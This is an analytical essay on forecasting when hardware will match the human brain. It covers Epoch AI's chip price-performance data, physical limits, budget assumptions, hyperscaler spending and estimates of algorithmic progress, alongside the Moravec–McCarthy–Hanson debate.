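Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gave a doubling time of 2.1 years for AI chips, with a range of 1.6 to 2.9. It also measured the gain from storing numbers in fewer bits, which the 32-bit curve leaves out. A chip can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and using fewer makes arithmetic faster but less precise, a loss that neural networks tolerate well. On average, AI chips ran about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit whole numbers, partly because designers had added circuits for these formats. At the usual rate of improvement, gains of that size would take seven to nine years.

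If a curve of computing prices switches to a lower-precision number format partway along, it will show a burst of progress that can be repeated only a few times, because after 8 bits, further halving leaves only 4, 2 and 1.

The same study found that the amount of memory on AI chips and the speed at which they can read it both doubled about every four years, while their arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. So for a machine that copies the brain synapse by synapse, memory falls further behind arithmetic with each generation of chips.

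### Epoch AI's measurement for 2026

Epoch AI has since replaced the list of models with a record of what buyers bought. For each quarter it divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold by the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

The sum covers 24 chips, each weighted by its share of spending. The older studies weighted popular and obscure chips equally.

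Performance here means bit-operations per second, which is the chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. By this measure, doubling a chip's speed by halving its precision is not an improvement. The H100, for example, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones, and both come to about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. At the H100's 2025 price of $26,000, a dollar bought about 6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second.

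The average for all chips sold was 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025, in constant dollars. The later figure is equivalent to about 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar with 16-bit numbers. The fitted trend is 49% growth a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI still gave this as the current trend in November 2026, but the sales data behind it end in 2025, so it doesn't account for 2026 prices.

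Performance per dollar grew unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, a rate at which doubling takes 12 years, and then by close to 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which accounted for almost four-fifths of spending by the end of 2025. Estimates of the trend therefore depend heavily on the period they cover.

Twelve quarters dominated by one change of product are too few to establish a trend, but a longer comparison gives some support. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold in nine years, which also works out to a doubling every 1.7 years. Two chips are also too few to establish a trend, though they span several generations.

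Neither comparison supports Kurzweil's claim that growth is accelerating. His formula implies about eightfold growth from early 2023 to the end of 2025, but Epoch AI measured 2.5-fold growth.

Sellers' margins distort these figures more than any other source of error. Epoch AI uses the market price for Nvidia's chips, but for Google's and Amazon's chips, which those companies made mostly for themselves, it uses the much lower cost of procuring them. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers two and a half times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, computing per dollar would jump without any advance in technology.

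The figures also describe peak speed, but the 2023 study put actual use at 20% to 70% of the peak when training AI systems and 5% to 20% for common supercomputer work. This gap matters less for D than for p, because a constant loss lowers the whole line without changing its slope. The prices cover the chip but not the rest of the server, the building or the electricity.

### How long growth can continue

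Transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms. In the mid-1970s the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres wide. By 2014, when the two-year cycle ended, the newest generation was labelled 14 nanometres. That is a reduction of about 200 times, or fifteen generations at 30% each. At two years per generation, nine more would have brought the width to half a nanometre in about 2032. That is the distance at which the pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats. This estimate is rough because the labels no longer match any one measurement on the chip.

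Designers can also build chips upwards. Flamm notes that three-dimensional transistors and wiring already pack circuits more tightly than the printed width suggests. But a commenter on the defence of Kurzweil's curve objected that stacking layers does not reduce the energy each transistor uses, so most of a tall chip would have to stay switched off to avoid overheating.

Energy per operation leaves more room. The most efficient AI chip in Epoch AI's 2023 study performed 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule with 32-bit numbers, or about 3.3 × 10⁻¹² joules for each. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and an ordinary 32-bit FLOP erases at least 32 bits:

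(3.3 × 10⁻¹²) / (32 × 3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 34 million, or 25 doublings

Energy efficiency has doubled about every three years, so the trend could continue for some 75 years before reaching that limit. A practical chip would have to stop well short of it. Carlsmith's figure of 500 bits erased in an 8-bit multiplication is about 60 times the minimum number, and a similar ratio for 32-bit arithmetic would shorten the trend by 18 years. Heat also jostles the electrons, so a reliable circuit must use well over the minimum energy per bit, and each tenfold increase in that energy would remove another ten years. If reliability takes a hundred times the minimum energy, about 37 years would remain. Circuits that avoid erasing bits could in principle go further, but they need more operations and more space.

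These are limits on energy, while the price curve measures the cost of buying chips. Electricity becomes a larger share of the cost of computing over time, because price-performance has improved faster than energy efficiency. If AI chips doubled their performance per dollar every 2.1 years for thirty years, and their performance per watt every three years, the cost of electricity would grow about twentyfold relative to the purchase price, so a forecast that extends the price curve for decades has to include it.

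Estimates of how much further computing can improve have depended heavily on which technology the forecaster expected next. Moravec thought in 1998 that components based on the wave behaviour of electrons could be a thousand times denser than the circuits of the day, and that single-molecule switches might fit a billion times more circuitry into a given volume. He expected the wave-based components to enter ordinary chips within about a decade, but the industry stayed with silicon transistors. Flamm studied the costs of silicon and expected the price of computing and the energy per computation to fall much more slowly than before, leaving better software as the main source of progress over the next fifty years.

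### Predictions that growth would end

Engineers have predicted many times that chips would soon stop improving. Moravec describes a wave of articles from the mid-1970s, when a chip held about ten thousand components and its details were barely wider than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Engineers warned that random variation in the number of impurity atoms would ruin most transistors, that wires would interfere with each other and that chips would overheat. Instead, progress sped up. Manufacturers switched to light of shorter wavelength, lowered voltages and found better insulators. Moravec says that many of the solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, unnoticed by the people who ran production.

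A second wave of warnings came in 1996, when newspapers and scientific magazines worried that progress might have only a decade left. New factories were about to cost a billion dollars each, and transistors would soon be so small that electrons would leak out of them. Moravec dismissed these fears too, but this time they were partly right. Transistors kept shrinking for well over ten years, on the faster two-year schedule. But within the decade heat, another of the worries, stopped clock speeds from rising, and the price-performance of ordinary processors has never again improved as fast as it did in the 1990s.

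Since 2000, the doubling time for computing per dollar has lengthened from one year to two or three. For a forecast that needs twenty more doublings, that change adds twenty to forty years. A commenter on *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* wrote that people who see no way to improve computing per dollar "have historically always been wrong". That is true of those who predicted a complete stop, but anyone who predicted this slowdown in 2000 would have been right.

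## From the price curve to a date: budgets and margins of error

The price curve gives the cost of brain-equivalent hardware in any future year. To get a date from it, a forecaster has to decide who will buy the hardware and how much they will pay.

### A $1,000 brain or a $1 million worker

Moravec set the budget at about $1,000. The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and came within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power. He expected their successors to pass it within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use such a rare machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available and physicists needed it for calculations that nothing else could do. He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, and he expected them to be available for $1,000 each in the 2020s.

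Grace asked in 2015 what such a machine would earn. If it lasts three years and replaces someone paid $50 an hour, it is worth about $1 million. This assumes that it works day and night:

3 years × 8,766 hours × $50 ≈ $1.3 million

Moravec's $1,000 threshold looks far too low, even for a machine that works only 40 hours a week. Over three years, a $1,000 brain working those hours costs 16 cents an hour, and Grace expected it to earn at least several hundred times that, which would make it worth about $310,000. Moravec's own condition was that the machine be cheaper than a human, and that happens long before its price falls to $1,000.

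Raising the budget a thousandfold means that price-performance needs ten fewer doublings. Grace assumed that price-performance grows tenfold every four years. At that rate, the larger budget brings the date forward by 12 years, or by 17 years if price-performance doubles every 1.7 years instead.

### Grace's 2015 dates

Grace priced computing by the hour. In 2015, one FLOP/s of capacity cost about $10⁻¹³ an hour, so the 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s that Moravec estimated for the brain cost about $3 an hour. The table compares this with other estimates of the brain's computing power and gives the year in which the hardware for each would cost as much as a person paid $100 an hour.

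| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Falls to $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | About 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | About 2019 |
| Emulation, spiking network | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Emulation, electrophysiology | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Emulation, metabolome | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

Grace concluded that the date lay somewhere in "a half-century long haze", which the world had already entered.

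Sandberg and Bostrom had made a similar calculation in 2008 for a $1 million machine. Using the price trend for supercomputers, they dated the three levels of emulation to 2019, 2033 and 2044. Using the trend for ordinary computers, they got 2042, 2068 and 2087. The brain estimates and the budget were the same in both cases, so the choice of price series alone moved the dates by 23 to 43 years.

### The same calculation at 2025 prices

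By Epoch AI's measure, a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, or 8.75 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits per operation. Dividing a brain estimate in FLOP/s by the second figure gives the cost in dollars of enough chips to match it. The crossing formula then gives the wait until a smaller budget could buy the same computing power. The waits in the table start at the end of 2025 and assume that computing power per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

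| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Cost in chips | Wait with $1,000 | Wait with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | $1,100 | 4 months | None |
| 10¹⁵ | $11,000 | 6 years | None |
| 10¹⁸ | $11 million | 23 years | 6 years |
| 10²² | $114 billion | 45 years | 29 years |
| 10²⁵ | $114 trillion | 62 years | 45 years |

With $1 million to spend, the buyer reaches the three emulation figures in about 2032, 2054 and 2071, so only the most detailed figure now gives a wait of about fifty years. Fifty years of doubling every 1.7 years multiplies price-performance by about 700 million. Since $1 million already buys 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a fifty-year wait implies that a brain needs 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The electrophysiology figure gives nearly the same wait only if the forecaster assumes that nobody will pay more than $1,000 for the machine.

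Grace's date for the most detailed emulation was 2055, sixteen years earlier than the new one. Most of the difference comes from the assumed rate of future progress. Grace assumed tenfold growth every four years, while the new estimate uses a doubling time of 1.7 years, which means tenfold growth every 5.6 years. Chip prices since 2015 explain little of the difference. Grace put the price of a billion FLOP/s at about $3, and by the end of 2025 it had fallen to just over one cent. That is a factor of about 260, or tenfold every 4.4 years. (Counting 32 bits per operation instead of 16 would halve the factor to about 130.)

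### How errors move the date

In the crossing formula, t = D × log₂(R / (p × B)), a tenfold underestimate of R makes the forecast too early by log₂(10), or about 3.3, doubling times. A tenfold overestimate of p or of the budget B has the same effect. At 1.7 years per doubling, each of these errors makes the forecast 5.6 years too early, however long the predicted wait was.

An error in the doubling time, D, instead changes the wait in proportion to its length. For a buyer with $1 million, Epoch AI's range of 1.4 to 2.3 years for D gives a wait of 5 to 8 years for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 24 to 39 years for 10²² and 37 to 62 years for 10²⁵. If D is really 2.3 years, the wait is about 35% longer than one calculated with 1.7 years. Once the calculated wait exceeds 16 years, that error is larger than the one caused by a tenfold mistake in estimating the brain's computing power.

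AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) shows the effect of D. It set the budget at $2.6 million, the cost of paying a worker $100 an hour around the clock for three years, and based its brain estimate of 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on communication between neurons. The resulting date ranged from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. The 41-year figure combined the largest shortfall, a factor of about 430, with price-performance growth of only 16% a year, which was close to the recent rate. At the long-run rate of 78% a year, the same shortfall would take ten and a half years to close.

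AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that hardware had already matched the brain at the cost of a human, a 45% chance that it would do so by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would take longer. At late-2025 prices, $2.6 million buys chips capable of 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is within AI Impacts' range for the brain and about a year of progress below the top of that range.

The brain estimate is still the largest source of error, because people disagree about it by far more than a factor of ten. Carlsmith's range for the brain's mechanisms, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, covers four orders of magnitude, or 23 years on the price curve. Moravec's figure and the figure for the most detailed emulation differ by eleven orders of magnitude, or 62 years.

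### Costs beyond the chips

The 2025 table prices only the chips, not the facility around them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated in August 2026 that a data centre of that name in Memphis, owned by the AI company SpaceXAI, had cost $35.8 billion. The data centre had the computing capacity of 1.112 million H100 chips, so each H100's worth of computing cost about $32,000. At the average chip price of late 2025, the chips alone would have cost about $11,000 for the same amount of computing. Including the rest of the facility nearly triples the price and delays every date in the table by about two and a half years. If programs also use only a third of the chips' peak speed, the two corrections together raise the price almost tenfold and delay the dates by about five and a half years.

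Communication between processors could add a further delay. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) priced three capacities of the brain separately. Hardware to match the brain's arithmetic cost at least $100,000, its long-term storage $300 to $3,000, and its internal communication $200 million to $7 billion. The same hardware supplies both arithmetic and communication, so a buyer pays for whichever is scarcer, not for the sum. If communication is scarcer, the lowest cost rises from $100,000 to $200 million, which adds 13 years at AI Impacts' rate of a tenfold price fall every four years. But this estimate relies on a supercomputer benchmark whose relevance to brains is doubtful.

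The price of memory has also jumped since the end of Epoch AI's data. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) reports that contract prices for server memory rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and forecasts a further rise of about 270% in 2026. Together, these increases would make server memory about six times as expensive as in mid-2025. They would add most to the price of a machine that stores every synapse.

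### Spending becomes the main driver

So far the budget has been a fixed sum, but AI developers have raised theirs every year. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computation used to train leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs were growing 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. The figures fit together well:

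3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

Measured by logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth and better price-performance for one quarter. If the budget grows by a factor g each year and price-performance by a factor h, the crossing formula becomes

t = log(R / (p × B)) / log(g × h)

With a fixed budget, improvements in price-performance take about 17 years to close a thousandfold gap in computation, but if the budget also grows 3.5-fold a year, the gap closes in about four. A forecaster who extended only the price curve in 2020 would have badly underestimated how much computation developers would soon be using.

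Spending seems to have sped up as well. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Their figure included staff costs. Staff and AI chips were the biggest expenses, while electricity was only 2% to 6% of the total.

Training computation is a total, though, and the crossing formula uses a rate. Developers can raise the total by running the same machine for longer. In an Epoch AI breakdown of the growth, chip speed rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. Only the first two make the machine faster, and together they multiply its speed by 2.4 a year. Computing capacity at the largest data centres has grown faster. Epoch AI finds that the record for one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024,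 or 3.3-fold a year.

Moravec suggested in 1998 that manufacturers might train robots' programs on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside each robot, then copy the results into every robot. If a robot's computer cost $1,000, the machine that trained it would cost about $1 million. He was right that copying would justify a bigger machine, but he underestimated how much bigger it would be.

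### The largest data centre in brains

By November 2026, Colossus 2 had grown to the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, the largest known capacity at one site. At about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per H100, its total capacity was about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Brain equivalents in the largest data centre |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 15 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.5 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,500 |
| 10²² | 0.15 |
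| 10²⁵ | 0.00015 |

Each H100 has about the computing power of one brain if Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ is right. On the electrophysiology figure, the entire site has about a seventh of a brain's computing power, and all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, equivalent to about 20 million H100s, have the computing power of two brains.

Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, or 0.37 of a brain on the electrophysiology figure of 10²² FLOP/s. If the record for a single site continued to double every seven months, it would reach that figure in mid-2028. Hyperion's schedule implies a doubling time nearer eleven months, which would move the date to spring 2029. A buyer with $1 million would have to wait until about 2054, 25 years longer, almost entirely because of the smaller budget.

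The same extrapolation breaks down for the most detailed emulation. If the largest site's computing power kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP/s in 2034. Even if price-performance continued to improve by 49% a year, that site would cost about $17 trillion, more than a tenth of what the world now produces in a year.

### How long spending can grow

The money comes mainly from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows their capital spending rising from $154 billion in 2023 to $777 billion in 2026, an average increase of about 70% a year. The consensus among analysts is that spending will reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then level off, at between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in each of the next three years.

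Capital spending at these companies is catching up with the cash their operations bring in. Across Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, Epoch AI found that spending grew 70% a year from 2023 to early 2026, while operating cash grew only 23%. On these trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers the same five companies and SpaceX, and forecasts that all six will spend more than they take in during 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. S&P generally assumes in its models that spending growth will slow from 2028.

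Lenders have been willing to fund companies that run short of cash. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for computing systems and data centres that Anthropic will use, under a plan the company announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. It concludes that finance is unlikely to be the near-term limit. The evidence is a little weaker than the total suggests, because Broadcom or Google, which profit from the project, back much of this debt. Investors did lend $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, but at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the supported debt. S&P Global (2026) likewise finds that the boom has so far lacked the fragile financing of the dot-com years. It sees the main risk as companies moving from cash to debt before their investments have paid off.

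More spending may also buy less computing. In August, TrendForce expected the big cloud companies' capital spending to rise 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and memory's share of it to rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If both forecasts are right, spending on everything except memory will fall by about a tenth in 2027. By October, TrendForce had raised its growth forecast for 2027 to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That would bring the combined capital spending of nine American and Chinese companies above $1.5 trillion, though some of the increase could again go toward more expensive parts.

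Individual developers can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the capacity of all AI chips sold each quarter grew 2.5-fold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their capacity each year while the world's tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. To keep capacity growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, and that spending is already close to 1% of world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI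 greatly sped up economic growth.

Construction takes time too. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, because larger projects need new data centres, then power plants and eventually chip factories. By its estimate, this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The largest sites have not slowed that much yet. Colossus 2, for example, quadrupled its capacity between October 2025 and June 2026. But chip factories take much longer to build than data centres, and Epoch AI expects a new one to take four to five years.

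Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* nonetheless argued that growth in both computing and investment could continue until 2030, but the analysts' consensus points to an earlier slowdown in investment. If spending levels off at about $1.2 trillion a year, the formula's g falls to 1 and computing purchases grow only as fast as price-performance, doubling every 1.7 years instead of every nine months.

Bigger budgets would then have brought the dates forward once, without permanently speeding up the trend. Going from a $1 million machine to the $35.8 billion Colossus 2 increased computing power by as much as about 26 years of price-performance growth would. Spending a whole year of hyperscaler budgets on a single machine would add the equivalent of less than nine more years. At Colossus 2's prices, that machine would perform about 4 × 10²² FLOP/s, enough for almost four brains on the electrophysiology figure.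 Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP/s on the same budget would take another 14 years.

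## Does enough hardware bring human-level AI?

The crossing formula estimates when enough hardware will be available. To predict human-level AI from that date, a forecaster has to assume that suitable software will exist by then or soon afterwards. Hans Moravec thought this was a safe assumption, because in his experience AI programs improved whenever researchers could afford faster machines. John McCarthy thought that the machines of the 1970s were already fast enough and that researchers lacked the ideas to program them. Katja Grace takes a position between the two, that cheap hardware makes human-level AI more likely but does not determine when it will arrive.

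### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

AI made little progress while computers got much faster, and Moravec's explanation was that AI researchers had not been using the faster computers. He estimated that computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. The first AI centres had the largest machines of the 1950s. Funding later shrank and more groups had to share it, so as prices fell, laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

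| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Cost | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |

By 1990 such a machine was so cheap that nobody had a reason to buy a slower one. The computing power available to each program then doubled about every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. Programs soon read print, transcribed speech and steered vehicles across the country.

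Faster machines also let researchers change their methods. At 1 MIPS, programmers tuned the best vision programs by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh its input against many hypotheses, but it had more adjustable settings than a person could manage, so it had to learn the settings from examples. Programs that read printed text also moved from hand-built detectors for parts of letters to systems that learned unusual typefaces.

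Whether a computer is fast enough depends partly on how long researchers will wait, as one of Moravec's examples shows. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same search would have taken almost five years. A 1960s computer with enough memory could have found the proof, but few researchers would have run an untested program for five years.

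Moravec compared AI to flight in his 1976 essay. He wrote that even a shingle will fly with enough power, and that engineers refined their aerodynamics only after they had crude aeroplanes to learn from. Moravec believed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems but lacked the computing power to run them.

### McCarthy's missing ideas

McCarthy called that belief "simply false". Moravec wanted a millionfold increase in computing power, but in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy doubted that the ideas of 1976 would produce human-level intelligence even with a billionfold increase. He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. He allowed that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase, so they disagreed mainly about whether more power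 would be enough.

McCarthy maintained for decades that AI lacked ideas rather than computing power. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He reported that most AI researchers expected to need new fundamental ideas, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would come. Guillén Torres reports in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* that McCarthy said in 1978 that success would take "1.7 Einsteins", two physicists of Maxwell's rank, five of Faraday's, and three-tenths of the Manhattan Project's funding.

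Moravec replied in *Ripples and Puddles* that McCarthy's position might be plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. A 1-MIPS machine can execute at most one instruction per byte, which is too few to do anything useful with the data. This is a strong argument about robots, but it leaves open how much computing power a program needs if it works only with text or mathematics.

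### Hanson's challenge

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson argued that if Moravec were right and progress depended on the power of the typical researcher's computer, a funder could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If progress depended instead on the most powerful machine that anyone in AI had, Moravec needed to show that nobody had had more than 1 MIPS. Hanson thought some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

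In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a version of that machine with 4,096 processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, while the workstation on his desk ran at 20. He also calculated that giving all the field's equipment to 1% of its sites would multiply their power by a hundred and gain about seven years, but he expected the political fallout to cost AI 90% of its funding. Hanson pointed out that the chosen sites would still have ten times as much power each, so by Moravec's logic even that would be an improvement.

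Moravec then made a small model in which computing halves in price every year, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each. They succeed in year 20. If 125 researchers share the same computing budget, the hardware is ready in year 17, and if ten share it, in year 14. But those ten would have to make all the discoveries of the original thousand in less time. Moravec thought they would fail, because discoveries depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

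With that answer, Moravec conceded that progress also depends on how many people are trying things. Hanson replied that the model needed a formula relating the number of successful trials to the number of researchers and the amount of computing they had. If extra researchers were always as productive as the first ones, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap. Few would recommend that plan, but a forecast based only on hardware gives no reason to reject it.

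Hanson also suspected that Moravec's examples were a biased sample. Chess, vision, speech and handwriting had all improved with computer speed, but many researchers had avoided these fields because they expected speed to be the obstacle, and had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Moravec answered that human intuition needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would help anyone collect the terabytes, and Moravec said only that computing power was limiting the rate of progress "under current circumstances". Language models later acquired much of this knowledge from text, which required both a huge supply of text and enough computing power to train on it.

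Grace's position allows both computing speed and ideas to matter. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Katja Grace*, she describes estimates of the brain's computing power as a way to judge when hardware could do what the brain does, "given the right software". AI Impacts therefore gives dates for human-level hardware without treating them as dates for human-level AI. Before hardware matches the brain, only a program more efficient than the brain can succeed. After that, each doubling of power allows less efficient programs to succeed, so a successful one should be easier to find, although forecasters still can't tell from this how long the search will take.

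### Measuring better methods

Since 2012, developers have made AI systems far more capable by training them with far more computation, as Moravec would have expected, and by using methods that nobody had in 1998, as McCarthy would have expected. To compare the two contributions, researchers measure algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method gets the same result with half the computation, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Effective compute is the physical computation multiplied by this gain.

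The cleanest measurements of software progress keep the task fixed. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider found that logic-puzzle programs from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many puzzles as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. On these puzzles, software and hardware therefore contributed about equally to two decades of progress.

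Both results appear in the review of earlier work by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who made the standard estimate for such models. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

Effective parameters are the actual number of parameters multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year, and effective data is defined the same way. A model from a later year can therefore reach the same loss with fewer parameters and less text. Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two growth rates. The computation needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval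 roughly 5 to 14 months), so efficiency rose almost threefold a year.

If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods multiplied effective compute by 22,000. Physical computation grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute grew 22-billion-fold in total. On a logarithmic scale, physical computation accounts for almost 60% of this growth. A second estimate puts physical computation's share of the improvement in performance at 60% to 95%, which supports Moravec's view but leaves a substantial share for new ideas.

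The estimate is fragile, however. Ho and colleagues did not directly observe a gain of 22,000, and their equation cannot separate better algorithms from better training data. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that this last assumption is false and cites a calculation by Parker Whitfill in which the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

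### Catching up with an earlier frontier

Estimates from 2025 are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures how quickly the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes for 2023 to 2025 gives a 60-fold fall a year, while the median slope gives 16-fold. For the following year, MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

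These trend lines often rest on only a few models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation. Epoch AI points out that, taken literally, a fivefold reduction each month compounds to a reduction of 5¹², or about 240 million times, in a year.

Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 3% of the training computation. This saves computation for whoever trains the small model, but the usual count leaves out the computation used to create the large one. Distillation is therefore little help in forecasting how much computation it takes to reach a level of ability for the first time.

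Ho's own best guess for all training methods is a tenfold efficiency gain each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Even that looked suspicious to him, because it would make the language model DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and is not very different in design.

Better data explain part of the gain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using different combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text had the same effect as 12.0 times as much computation, and newer designs the same effect as 3.7 times as much. The combined gain was about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two.

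### Gains that appear only at large scale

Progress may look slow in such experiments because the models are small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much computation each had saved. Most had reduced computation by less than a factor of two, and all the tested changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Adding other studies' estimates for untested improvements raised the total to less than 100, far short of 22,000.

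They then compared two designs at several sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer, introduced in 2017, looks at all the tokens in a passage directly and is the basis of today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with size. If the LSTM's loss (above an unavoidable minimum) falls with computation C as C^(−a) and the transformer's as C^(−b), with b larger than a, the LSTM needs computation proportional to C^(b/a) to match a transformer that uses C. Dividing by C gives

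compute-equivalent gain ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

The gain from switching from the LSTM to an early transformer grows as developers spend more, even if nobody invents anything after the transformer. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, it is a factor of 352. A 2022 correction to the advice on how to divide computation between a larger model and more text contributed another factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. All the other changes contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

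The rate of progress depends on the choice of comparison model. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that recent transformers gain 63% a year on the LSTM as training runs grow. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so their rate of progress is zero.

The main weakness of this study is that it extrapolates far beyond its data. The largest models had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results only cover compute below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend the trend by five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also put much less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

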